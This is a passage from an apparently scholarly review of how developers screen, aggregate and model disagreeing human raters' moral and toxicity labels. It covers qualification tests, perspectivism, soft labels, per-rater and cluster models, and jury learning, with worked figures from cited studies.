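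In separate interviews with nine workers, most said they put the instructions first, mainly because they needed to be paid. One said that clients "are not looking for my opinion". Another would use their own idea of hate speech unless the client gave a definition. But one worker left tasks that conflicted with their values, so some raters screen themselves out before any test does.

Most of these raters, then, tried to set their beliefs aside when they had rules to follow. The tweet experiment suggests that raters' beliefs can still affect their ratings even when they try to do this, at least when the rules are brief.

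### When a developer may choose raters by their verdicts

A developer can reply that a company enforcing a content policy is responsible for that policy and needs raters who can apply it, not vote on it. Under a rulebook, even a sincere label can be a mistake if it misapplies the rules. Rejecting a candidate who keeps making such mistakes doesn't suppress a moral view, because the developer never claimed that the dataset records raters' views.

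This defense works for prescriptive tasks, in which raters apply a rulebook, as long as the rules determine the answers to the test questions. A candidate can then pass while disagreeing with the policy, just as a referee can enforce a rule they would like to abolish. Some people may be unable or unwilling to apply rules they disagree with, and the developer can fairly hire someone else.

A qualification test fails when the rules don't settle which answer is right. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call the rater's remaining freedom to judge "alignment discretion". They give the example of a tired user who asks a chatbot what might be wrong. The policy contains three principles: be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce patients' anxiety. These can conflict, because an accurate list of possible diseases is frightening, and soothing the user by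 telling them to relax may be inaccurate. Raters who accept all three principles will choose different replies if they rank the principles differently.

Buyl and colleagues compare labelers' discretion with the freedom judges have when the law doesn't settle a case, a subject of debate in legal philosophy. They draw on Ronald Dworkin's distinction between rules, which either apply or don't, and principles, which judges must weigh against one another. Judges usually work within precedent and review, but labelers typically choose between two replies without giving reasons. In two large safety datasets, the researchers found that labelers had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily.

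That finding also supports verdict gates, since choosing like-minded raters would probably make their discretion less arbitrary. But the labels would then consistently follow a ranking of principles that the policy doesn't state, and people outside the company could read the policy and still not know how the model would treat the tired user. If the developer wants accuracy to outweigh comfort, it can write that in the policy, and candidates who disagree can then follow the rule.

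For InstructGPT's final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness, and explained when to make exceptions. For borderline cases that these rules didn't settle, they told labelers to consider which reply they would rather receive from an assistant, and to use their best judgment. A qualification test that scores candidates on such cases rewards them for sharing the researchers' preferences. The policy had also changed, since labelers had put helpfulness first when producing the training data. A good labeler would have ranked some of the same replies differently under the two policies, so a test's answer key is correct for only one version of the rules.

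To keep a test that screens raters by their verdicts within this defense, a developer can cite the rule that decides each question. People who disagree about the policy could then read the rules and answer the questions independently, and the developer could drop any question on which their answers differ. The developer can still use the dropped questions in the main task, but would need to decide how to treat raters who disagree.

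The defense also covers only the use the policy was written for. Anyone who later reuses the labels as evidence of what people consider right or wrong will be treating a company's rules as public opinion, when the test has already screened out candidates who held other opinions.

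## Perspectivism and models that keep disagreement

Developers use attention checks, agreement scores and qualification tests to decide whose labels count before training begins. Perspectivism is the view that they should instead keep the disagreement among raters, in both the data and the model. Its supporters can accept removing raters who never read the items, but they oppose treating a carefully considered minority label as an error.

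Weak perspectivism only requires developers to publish every rater's labels, while the strong form also requires them to train and evaluate models on those labels. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) makes roughly the same distinction. An earlier definition of weak perspectivism, from *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021), was looser and let developers collect many labels and then reduce them to one. Under that definition, even deleting every item that lacks a statistically significant majority is weakly perspectivist, although it is a strict kind of consensus filtering.

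Prabhakaran and colleagues found that most datasets come with a single combined label, so even the weak form would change common practice. This form lets later users take a majority vote, apply their own filter or do neither. The main risk is to privacy, because a list of someone's moral verdicts, published with their age and region, could help identify them.

### The argument for keeping disagreement

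The argument for keeping disagreement has three premises: moral disagreement often reflects careful thought, aggregating labels hides that disagreement, and hiding it misleads the model's users or wrongs the people whose judgments are overruled.

There is good evidence that raters who disagree have often thought about their judgments. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' raters, for example, still stood by most of their reasons a month later. But Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues describe many other causes of disagreement in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024). Some apparent mistakes by Venezuelan image labelers arose because Spanish words and their English equivalents cover slightly different objects. In another study, people were less willing to say that someone had broken a rule than to confirm the facts that amount to breaking it. A rater who hesitates to call an act "wrong" may likewise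 be thinking about what will happen to the person who did it.

The second premise is true by definition if a dataset gives only one label per item. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) add in *Dealing with Disagreements* that majority votes can contradict one another even when every rater is consistent. Suppose two of five raters consider all white lies wrong, and three raters label each item. An item about praising a bad haircut might go to those two and one of the others, and get the label "wrong". A nearly identical item about a bad cake might go to the three other raters and get "acceptable". A model would then have to learn from a pair of contradictory labels that no single rater would have given.

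Of the third premise's two claims, the one about misleading users is easier to defend. If a chatbot tells someone that missing a cousin's wedding is acceptable, they may not realize that a third of raters disagreed. Basile and colleagues worry about models presenting a majority's opinion as objective advice.

It is harder to show that a model is unjust to people who disagree with its output, because losing a vote isn't in itself an injustice. Fleisig and colleagues quote Edenberg and Wood's point that free societies find fair terms of cooperation without everyone agreeing. The case for injustice is stronger if the same people lose every time, if developers recruited few of them, or if they bear the consequences of the model's decisions.

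### Soft labels

The simplest way to train on disagreement is to replace an item's single label with a soft label, which records the share of raters who chose each answer. Developers usually train such models by minimizing cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the labels in the data. If a share *s* of raters said "wrong" and the model gives "wrong" a probability *m*, the penalty is

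*L*(*m*) = −*s* ln *m* − (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *m*)

The slope of this curve is −*s*/*m* + (1 − *s*)/(1 − *m*). It is negative when *m* is below *s*, zero when they are equal and positive when *m* is above *s*, so the penalty is lowest when the model's prediction matches the raters' split. The same is true with more than two answers. With *s* = 0.3, the penalty is 0.61 at *m* = 0.3, but 0.69 at *m* = 0.5 and 0.76 at *m* = 0.1. A majority label would change *s* from 0.3 to 0 and push the model toward predicting a zero probability that the act is wrong.

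The penalty does not distinguish considered labels from careless ones. In the earlier example, where random clicking raised the share of "wrong" labels from 30% to 32%, the model would learn to predict 32%. A majority vote would have hidden both the careless labels and the real dissent.

Soft labels also omit who dissented. If 30% of raters object to each of two acts, the soft labels are identical whether the same raters object to both or different raters object to each.

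### Scruples and the best possible score

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) used soft labels for moral verdicts on 32,766 anecdotes from the Reddit forum described earlier. It kept the split of verdicts for each anecdote, with a median of eight verdicts per anecdote and 626,714 in total. Voters could blame the author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. The model's task was to predict the share of votes for each option.

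When voters disagree, even a perfect model can't match every label. Suppose 60% of a forum would blame a post's author, 40% would blame the other person, and each label is the majority vote of three members. The majority will blame the author only 65% of the time, so a model that estimates the split exactly will still get about a third of such labels wrong.

Lourie and colleagues estimated the best possible score by imagining an oracle that knows the true split of opinion on every anecdote, but not which votes people cast. They used the observed votes and the general pattern across anecdotes to work out which splits are plausible, then averaged the oracle's score over those possibilities. In simulations, the estimate was within about 3% of the oracle's real score, even with only three votes per item.

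| Predictor | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Macro-F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for all five verdicts | 1.609 | – |
| Model with the best cross-entropy | 1.030 | 0.302 |
| People | – | 0.490 |
| Oracle (estimated) | 0.742 | 0.707 |

Macro-F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1, giving rare and common verdicts equal weight. The models are long out of date, but the ceiling comes from the votes, so newer models can't score 1 on this data either. The oracle predicts votes rather than considered judgments, so if some people voted as a joke or copied a popular comment, the estimate counts the result as real disagreement. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to each post, partly to make the votes more independent.

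Training on soft labels, which preserve the split in votes, helped only a little. On a separate development set of anecdotes, one language model had a cross-entropy of 1.043 after training on majority votes and 1.027 after training on soft labels. That closed about 5% of the gap to the oracle. Treating every vote as a separate training example did no better than training on majority votes, possibly because some anecdotes had thousands more votes than others and dominated the training.

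Lourie and colleagues also tried to separate controversy among voters from the model's uncertainty. A model that gives "author is wrong" a probability of 50% may be predicting an evenly split vote, or it may be unable to predict which way a united forum would vote. They had the model predict a range of possible splits instead of a single one, so a narrow range around 50% indicates controversy and a wide one indicates uncertainty. This version also scored 1.027.

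Even this project filtered workers by agreement. Lourie and colleagues first used MACE to vet the paid workers who chose the less ethical of two actions for a companion dataset.

### One output per rater

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built a model with a separate output for each rater, to preserve that rater's pattern of answers. The outputs share the layers that process the text, but each has its own final layer, trained on that rater's labels. They tested the model on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen raters had labeled the posts as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. To compare the model with ordinary training, they took a majority vote of its 18 predicted labels for each post.

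| Model | F1 for the majority label | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority votes | 57.3 | 21 minutes |
| A separate model for each rater | 53.5 | 158 minutes |
| A shared model with one output per rater | 59.5 | 22 minutes |

The shared model predicted the majority label slightly better than a model trained specifically to do so. Its predicted labels also varied most on posts where real raters disagreed, so a developer could use that variation to decide which posts to send to a human moderator.

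The results were weaker on an emotion dataset with 82 raters, where the shared model beat the baseline on only two of six emotions. Many raters had contributed too few labels to train the model's outputs for them. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, the shared model beat the baseline on four emotions, though the scores still largely overlapped.

A careless rater gets an output too, so if someone clicked "hateful" on everything, their output will be trained to do the same. A developer can find and delete that output after training, which is impossible with soft labels because they mix everyone's answers together. The shared layers will still have learned a little from the careless labels.

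Rater embeddings represent individuals more efficiently. An embedding is a list of numbers that the model learns for each rater and combines with the text of the item. Raters who label items similarly get similar numbers, so the model can use one person's labels to help predict another's. Frenda and colleagues describe a version inspired by recommender systems, which use the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict whether someone will like a film. They report that such personalized models predict individuals' judgments of offensive text and emotions better than general ones.

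### Clusters of like-minded raters

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give each cluster of like-minded raters its own output. They calculate Cohen's kappa for every pair of raters on the items both labeled, and use 1 minus kappa as the distance between them. Software then groups raters who are close together, usually into three clusters. The majority within each cluster decides its label. For example, eleven raters of posts in Nigerian Pidgin formed clusters of three, three and five.

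The researchers tested this on 40 datasets in 18 languages. They took a majority vote across the clusters' predictions and compared it with the majority label. The table shows the average macro-F1, here out of 100:

| Task | Trained on majority votes | One output per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 61.2 | 73.9 |
| Sentiment | 42.7 | 54.1 |
| Emotion | 45.1 | 49.2 |

Some of this improvement probably comes from baseline models that failed to train properly. On hate speech in isiZulu, the majority-vote model scored 21.0, about the score for answering "neutral" every time, while the alternative scored 89.7. Without that dataset, the average gain on hate speech falls from 12.7 points to 8. The isiZulu data also had only three raters, so each formed a "cluster" of one. Belay and colleagues report results for real clusters on just 15 datasets. The method also sometimes failed badly. On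 sentiment in Amharic, which also had only three raters, the score fell from 53.6 to 26.7.

These scores also can't show whether the models represent minorities well, because the test labels are majority votes. Belay and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest testing against soft labels. Fleisig and colleagues note that most perspectivist papers likewise collect everyone's views but then grade the model on how well it predicts the majority's.

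### The 2025 Learning with Disagreements contest

Learning with Disagreements is a recurring public competition in which research teams predict how raters will disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which scored fifteen teams on how closely they predicted the split of labels and each rater's own label. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and logical inference, so the results are only indirect evidence about moral judgments.

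Predicting individual raters' labels was difficult, and only four teams ranked above a baseline that always gave the most common label. On the irony data, which had 506 raters, the best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team was significantly better than the baseline. On the inference data, the best system had an error rate of 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the baseline. But those labels came from Weber-Genzel and colleagues' four raters, and the systems could use the reasons those raters had written. Crowdsourced moral datasets are usually more like the irony data, with many raters who each label a small share of the items.

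*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the overall winner on both tasks, a language model that receives as many of a rater's past labels as fit in its prompt and then predicts that rater's next label. The past labels greatly improved its predictions, while demographic information made almost no difference. The runner-up, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), used ten past labels per rater. All three of the top systems predicted individual raters first and added up the predictions to get the split.

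Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the contest couldn't show whether a model can predict the views of someone with no labels in the training data. A developer needs a model that can do this if a dataset is to stand in for a wider population.

### Moral values and offense in 21 countries

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) examined whether moral values help explain disagreement about offensive language. They had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate online comments in English and then complete a questionnaire about six moral concerns, including care, loyalty and purity. Each of the 4,554 comments received at least 24 ratings, including at least three from each of eight regions.

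The majority label could depend on where the raters lived, and a developer who recruited in only one region would not have seen this. One comment asked whether growing American support for things like abortion and same-sex marriage changed God's law. Most raters in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American groups found it offensive, but most in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and the "Sinosphere", a group of Asian countries, did not.

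Davani and colleagues also sorted raters into six clusters by their moral values, and none of the clusters coincided with a region. They then calculated the ratio of agreement within each group to agreement between that group and everyone else. The highest ratio for any group was 1.46, in a cluster whose members cared little about purity. In another cluster, whose members scored low on most of the moral concerns, the ratio was only 0.75, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. Across regions, the ratio ranged from 1.00 for the Sinosphere to 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa.

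Agreement was low within all of these groups, at 0.07 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Knowing someone's region or moral cluster is therefore little help in predicting how they will rate a particular comment.

Some of the disagreement may still come from careless or confused raters. Davani and colleagues removed anyone who failed one of five control questions, but all five used clearly inoffensive comments, so a rater who clicked "not offensive at all" every time would have passed. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they didn't understand about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. If people in some regions are less willing to admit confusion, part of the apparent cultural difference could come from misreading.

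### Objections and replies

Critics can object that perspectivism lets noise in, and the mathematics of soft labels supports this objection. Basile and colleagues concede that a dataset full of disagreement can be noisy as well as rich, and they list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem. Fleisig and colleagues expect perspectivism to see limited use until developers can maintain quality without discarding disagreement. They recommend control items that nobody could reasonably dispute, checks of raters' consistency and several rounds of qualification tasks. Consistency checks and qualification tasks can also remove thoughtful dissenters, as earlier sections showed. But a developer can drop people who fail checks with no moral content and keep every label from the rest. NUTMEG's results on politeness showed that removing noise can work better than keeping all the raw disagreement.

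Perspectivist work can also assume that everyone in a demographic group thinks alike. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of hate speech in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not individually predict disagreement well. In another study, people's use of social media and their opinions about online toxicity were very helpful predictors. The low agreement within every group in D3CODE is also evidence against this assumption, although one team in the 2025 contest found nationality and ethnicity useful. Modeling individuals avoids the assumption, but developers still need to recruit people from many backgrounds because a model can't preserve views that weren't collected.

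Another criticism of perspectivism is that it leaves decisions unmade. A moderator has to keep or delete a post, and a chatbot usually gives one reply, so somebody has to turn the raters' disagreement into a decision. Fleisig and colleagues criticize perspectivist researchers for often not stating whether a question has a correct answer, whose views should count, and whether they should count equally. Giving each user the answer they would prefer doesn't settle these questions. It also raises the question of when personalization is appropriate, since a personalized answer could confirm misinformation that the user believes.

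Perspectivists can reply that filtering involves the same decision, made earlier and less visibly. If the dataset keeps the labels, a later developer can change the decision without paying for new ones. Some preferences that seem to conflict are also compatible. In an example from Fleisig and colleagues, one rater prefers a reply because it is non-discriminatory and another prefers a different reply because it is concise, but a third reply could be both. In the remaining cases, someone must choose whose predicted views determine the result, and jury learning makes that choice explicit.

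People can disagree about a question that has a correct answer, as the different meanings of "no ground truth" showed, so disagreement alone doesn't mean that no view is better. *Whose Values?* (2025), which concerns the values expressed in social media posts, combines the two claims when it describes labels with no single correct answer "that everyone agrees with". Perspectivism doesn't need the claim that no view is better, because recording a view doesn't mean endorsing it, as Delphi's developers argued. Davani and colleagues don't treat any culture's labels as more correct than another's, but they also say that differences between groups don't necessarily justify different moderation policies.

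Some arguments for perspectivism require that some views be better than others. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a rater from an affected community may know more about an item than the others do, in which case the average label may be the prejudiced one. They also observe that every task has bounds. "Painting" and "bird" are both reasonable labels for a painting of a bird, but "cat" isn't. A developer of a moral dataset must also decide whether approval of torture is a perspective to preserve or a label to exclude. Fleisig and colleagues advise making such bounds explicit when designing the task, so that people who disagree can contest them.

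## Jury learning

Jury learning predicts how each rater in a dataset would label a new item, then uses the predictions for a chosen mix of those raters to decide the result. Unlike a soft label, it keeps track of who disagrees. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Jury Learning* for developers who have to make a decision when raters disagree. They tested it only on toxic comments, so their results are indirect evidence about moral judgments.

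### Predicting each rater's label

The data came from Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), who surveyed 17,280 people in the United States for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. The survey covered 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment from 0 (not at all toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and most people rated 20 comments. If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", two raters of the same comment disagree about 36% of the time.

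Like the rater embeddings described earlier, the model borrows from recommender systems, but nobody has rated a new comment as viewers have rated a film. Gordon and colleagues therefore join a recommender network to a text model that can relate the new comment to similar ones. The combined model works in four steps:

1. The text model turns the comment into a list of numbers that represents its content.
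2. The network adds numbers for the rater's groups, such as race, gender, politics and age, which it has learned from the labels of everyone in those groups.
3. It adds numbers for the individual rater, which capture how that person differs from the rest of their groups.
4. It combines all these numbers into a predicted score from 0 to 4. Part of the network multiplies them together, so it can learn that a certain rater is strict about religious insults but relaxed about swearing.

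### From twelve seats to a verdict

The developer then allots the seats on a jury, which has twelve by default but can be any size. A seat can go to a particular rater, to any member of a group or to someone with several characteristics, such as a liberal Asian woman. Software fills the seats at random with raters who fit, predicts their scores and averages them. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median of the averages as the verdict. The median limits the influence of an unusual jury or a few badly predicted raters, but it can't correct an error that affects most raters.

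Suppose the model predicts an average score of 1.4 for group A and 0.7 for group B, and a comment counts as toxic if the verdict is above 1. If A has *a* of the twelve seats, the expected verdict is

(1.4*a* + 0.7(12 − *a*)) / 12

| Seats for A | Seats for B | Average score | Verdict | Share of juries above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.875 | not toxic | 19% |
| 5 | 7 | 0.99 | not toxic | 48% |
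| 6 | 6 | 1.05 | toxic | 64% |

The last column assumes that predicted scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. When A goes from five seats to six, the verdict flips, but the share of juries that find the comment toxic rises only from 48% to 64%. With five seats, a fresh draw of 100 juries would give the opposite verdict about a third of the time. Gordon and colleagues' software displays the share of juries on each side, so a moderator can see how close the decision was.

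The result also depends on the method for combining jurors' scores. If everyone in A scored the comment 1.4 and everyone in B scored it 0.7, A's six jurors would only tie in a vote, and A would need a seventh juror to win. Gordon and colleagues average the scores when raters use a scale and take a majority vote when raters answer yes or no. A developer's choice of answer format could therefore reverse a verdict even if every juror's opinion stayed the same.

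### Changing the jury

A developer can let the jury vary with the topic. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, six seats stay the same for every tweet, and the other six go to women if the tweet contains "#metoo" and to Black raters if it contains "#blm". A developer of a moral dataset might seat more parents for items about raising children. But people may disagree about who has relevant experience, and on a topic such as abortion that disagreement is part of the moral dispute.

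The software can also search for a counterfactual jury, the smallest change in seats that would reverse the verdict. It minimizes

Σ (*p*ₖ − *p*\*ₖ)²

where *p*ₖ is the number of seats group *k* has now and *p*\*ₖ is the number it would have on the new jury. The total number of seats must stay the same, and the new verdict must fall on the other side of the threshold. Starting from three seats for A, the answer is six, so the verdict was three seats away from flipping. Starting from five, it was only one seat away.

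Because the changes are squared, taking three seats from one group adds 9 to the total, while taking one seat from each of three groups adds only 3. A jury with small cuts to several groups therefore counts as closer to the original than a jury with a large cut to one. A community can use the search to see how fragile a decision is, but a developer could also use it to find the least noticeable change that produces the verdict they want.

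### How accurate the predicted jurors are

Gordon and colleagues tested their model on 5,000 comments that it had not seen in training. They measured how far its predictions were from each rater's real score, on average:

| Model | Average error per rater |
|---|---|
| Standard model, one prediction for everyone | 0.90 |
| Jury learning with groups but no individual information | 0.81 |
| Full jury learning | 0.61 |

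Group membership accounts for less than a third of the improvement. The rest comes from what the model learned about individuals, so it can make different predictions for two jurors with the same demographic profile.

The full model also narrowed the differences in accuracy between groups. The standard model's error was 1.12 for Black raters, 0.87 for White raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. With jury learning, the errors were 0.65, 0.60 and 0.62, respectively.

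Averaging a jury's scores cancels some of the errors. On 550 comments with ten ratings each, the average error for the whole panel was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard model. But 0.27 is much larger than the 0.05 margin by which A's sixth seat decided the verdict. Drawing 100 juries reduces random errors further, but not errors that the jurors share.

The model did less well in a later comparison. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) tested their own version of jury learning on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods, but did much worse on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data. This may be because only 40% of the raters in that dataset overlapped between training and testing, compared with at least 85% in the others, and the model learns nothing about individuals whose labels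 are missing from the training data.

Xu and colleagues' own model, DEM-MoE, makes each prediction with a few specialized subnetworks, which it selects based on the text, the rater and the rater's demographics. It beat every other method in every demographic group on the toxicity data. On chatbot safety ratings, where demographics predicted little, a fine-tuned language model did best. Xu and colleagues note that their model is still untested on moral reasoning.

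### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit and asked each to design a jury for an imaginary social media platform. They analyzed 16 of the juries, leaving out two whose designers had used "Other" to mean "anyone". Compared with the dataset's raters, who were 74% White, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members.

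On average, these juries reversed the standard model's classification of 13.6% of comments. Those comments tended to be more divisive. Pairs of raters had disagreed about them 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

Some reversals may have had causes other than the jury's composition. The standard model and jury learning would sometimes make different predictions even if the jury matched the original pool of raters. Running jury learning with a jury that matches that pool, and then with the moderators' juries, would isolate the effect of composition.

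The moderators could choose jurors only by race, gender and politics, but other traits were more strongly linked to ratings. Kumar and colleagues found that, with other characteristics held constant, gender had no significant effect on the odds of calling a random comment toxic, and political differences were small. Belonging to a racial minority raised the odds by 13%, identifying as LGBTQ+ by 64%, and considering religion very important by 84%. These are averages over all comments, so race or gender could still matter a lot for comments about race or gender.

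Most of the moderators said they were aiming for diversity, equal representation or fairness, which is different from matching a population. Non-binary people were about 1% of Kumar and colleagues' raters, but one seat on a twelve-person jury is 8.3%, so a jury of that size must either leave them out or give them about eight times their share. A developer who wants a moral dataset to record what a population thinks would need a larger jury with seats in proportion to the population.

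### Seats for the people a statement targets

A moderator choosing jurors may not recognize whom a comment insults, or may pick people who share the moderator's own views. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) automates this choice. One model predicts which groups a statement targets. Another predicts each rater's rating from the text and a written description of the rater, including their demographics and online experiences. The system then uses the predicted ratings of raters who belong to the targeted groups.

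Fleisig and colleagues argue that raters from the group a statement targets would suffer most if it were harmful and usually have the most relevant experience. Their system can flag statements on which these raters disagree with the majority for a human moderator to review.

On the same toxicity data, the system's error in predicting the targeted group's average rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that used only the text. Identifying the targeted groups was harder. On 100 comments that the researchers labeled by hand, the system identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least some of them 81% of the time, so it would have consulted none of the right people for about a fifth of the comments.

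Fleisig and colleagues' model doesn't need to track individuals across their labels, which reduces the risk to privacy but makes it less accurate. Its error across all raters was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for jury learning. A version given only raters' race, social media use and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem did about as well as one given their full demographics.

This approach is harder to apply to everyday moral items. Missing a cousin's wedding may hurt the cousin, but datasets don't record cousins as a group. In other cases, people disagree about who is affected. Someone who opposes abortion may count the fetus as the main victim, so building software to treat women as the affected group would already favor one side of the dispute.

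Members of a targeted group may also disagree among themselves. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge posts containing slurs against their own communities. Some members of these communities have reclaimed the slurs as terms of solidarity. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. The sample was small and came from professional networks in AI, so it can't show how divided whole communities are. But if these raters are typical, the verdict of a few jurors chosen to represent the targeted group would depend heavily on which members were chosen.

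*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) proposes replacing human raters with language models that play members of the targeted group or outsiders. This avoids the difficulty of recruiting people, but the labels aren't anyone's judgments. When Xu and colleagues added ratings from similar simulated people to their training data, results improved on some datasets but not others. They advise never replacing real people's ratings with simulated ones.

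### Juries for moral questions and language models

Before jury learning, researchers had combined predicted votes on moral dilemmas in an approach called virtual democracy. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) is an early example. According to *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), the system learns a model of each person's preferences, summarizes those models and applies a voting rule to the dilemma at hand. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) applied virtual democracy to the Moral Machine's self-driving car dilemmas, but with one model per country. This treats each country as a single voter and hides the disagreement among its people.

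*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024), which Gordon coauthored, extends juries to language models. Each juror scores a possible reply, and a formula called a welfare function combines the scores. Suppose eight of twelve jurors would give one reply 0.9 and the other four would give it 0.2, while all twelve would give a second reply 0.6. A developer who maximizes the average score would choose the first reply, which averages 0.67, but one who maximizes the lowest score would choose the second. How much a dissatisfied minority counts therefore depends on the welfare function as well as the choice of jurors.

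*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) used a similar approach to train a model that writes consensus statements. A second model used each person's written opinion to predict how much that person would agree with a draft, and a welfare function combined the predictions.

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) tested simulated juries on moral questions. Each juror had weights on six moral concerns, such as care, authority and purity, and ranked possible answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman set the typical weights by hand to represent people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, so the results illustrate the method but are not evidence about real moral change.

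Juries from different centuries chose different answers on gender equality and marriage. When a jury included jurors from all three centuries, the outcome depended on the voting rule. The 16th-century jury's favorite usually won under two rules that focus on jurors' first choices, while the 20th-century jury's favorite usually won under two that compare full rankings.

In recent papers, "LLM jury" often means something different from jury learning. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) and *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), the jurors are language models that give their own verdicts rather than predict what particular people would say.

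### Seats as weights, and who sets them

Allocating jury seats among groups weights their scores. If group *k* has a share *s*ₖ of the seats and an average predicted score *m*ₖ, the average jury score is Σ *s*ₖ*m*ₖ. Giving group A six of twelve seats therefore gives its average score a weight of one half.

Unlike ordinary reweighting, jury learning can predict a minority's views on items that nobody from the minority labeled, and it lets the developer change the weights later without retraining the model. But some of the deciding votes are guesses about how people who never saw the item would judge it.

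Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer choosing the jury could leave out a relevant group or seat racist jurors, and that a model with racist jurors would be racist. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try other juries, so that people can object much as lawyers in American courts can challenge the improper removal of jurors. But a company can ignore these objections because no judge rules on them.

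Gordon and colleagues' best reply, which resembles the perspectivists', is that an ordinary model also has a jury, made up of whoever happened to label its data. That doesn't show that any particular jury is fair. The public also may not trust juries. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), participants preferred expert panels to juries of real users, and 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views.

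### Jurors who cannot deliberate

Gordon and colleagues say they borrowed only two features of real juries, the selection of jurors and the group vote. Real jurors can also hear an argument, ask for context, change their minds or refuse to take part. Kumar and colleagues paid each rater $1 for a survey that took about 13 minutes, and a developer can use predictions of those raters' views to judge any number of new comments.

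The raters may also have answered a different question from the one the developer wants to settle. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, 30% of people would never remove a comment from a platform, including some who had rated a comment "extremely toxic". A jury's verdict that a comment is toxic therefore doesn't show that the jurors want it deleted. Similarly, a rater who considers insincere praise wrong may not object to a chatbot helping someone write it.

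Raters' views can also go out of date, so Freedman proposes regularly recruiting new jurors and retiring old ones. If a population's values shift by at most δ in each period and the jury includes people from the last ω periods, outdated views add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the jury's error, or 2δ for five periods. Keeping jurors for fewer periods reduces this error but leaves a smaller jury unless the developer recruits more people each time.

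### Group seats and missing jurors

A juror who fills a seat reserved for a group may not represent that group's views. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied three datasets on offensive or unsafe content in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same item. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

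However, Wang and colleagues also found that demographic information was more useful for predicting the average rating of a group or of all raters than individual ratings. Personal differences tend to cancel out in an average, while small differences between groups remain. This supports using group seats to adjust the average of many juries, but not treating one juror as a group's representative. Gordon and colleagues try to discourage that mistake by showing where each juror falls within the range of their group's views.

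A jury can also include only people who made it into the dataset. Kumar and colleagues required raters to live in the United States, have an approval rate of at least 95% on past work, and pass a screening that included an attention check and an open question about what "toxic" means. A jury can't include anyone who failed one of these requirements, even a sincere dissenter. When Gordon and colleagues ran the moderators' juries, they also had to drop about 4% of the requested types of juror because too few people in the dataset had the right combination of traits.

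Weak screening causes the opposite problem, because the model also learns to imitate careless raters. In the earlier example, two thirds of the apparent members of a small religion had clicked "yes" to every question. If a developer reserved four of twelve jury seats for that religion, careless raters would fill between two and three of them on average. Their share of the decision would rise from about 2% in the original pool to more than 20% on the jury.

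## Which values a trained model takes from each choice

Suppose 100 raters judge the same act. Sixty sincerely call it wrong, 30 sincerely call it not wrong, and 10 click "wrong" without reading. What a model learns from these labels depends on the developer's method:

| Method | "Wrong" and "not wrong" labels that count | Training target for "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70 and 30 | 100% |
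| Soft label from all raters | 70 and 30 | 70% |
| Soft label after an imperfect attention check | 57 and 27 | 67.9% |
| Soft label after a perfect validity filter | 60 and 30 | 66.7% |
| Agreement filter that drops all dissenters | 70 and 0 | 100% |
| Consensus filter that requires 80% agreement | none | none |
| Jury with half its seats for dissenters | 6 and 6 | 50% |

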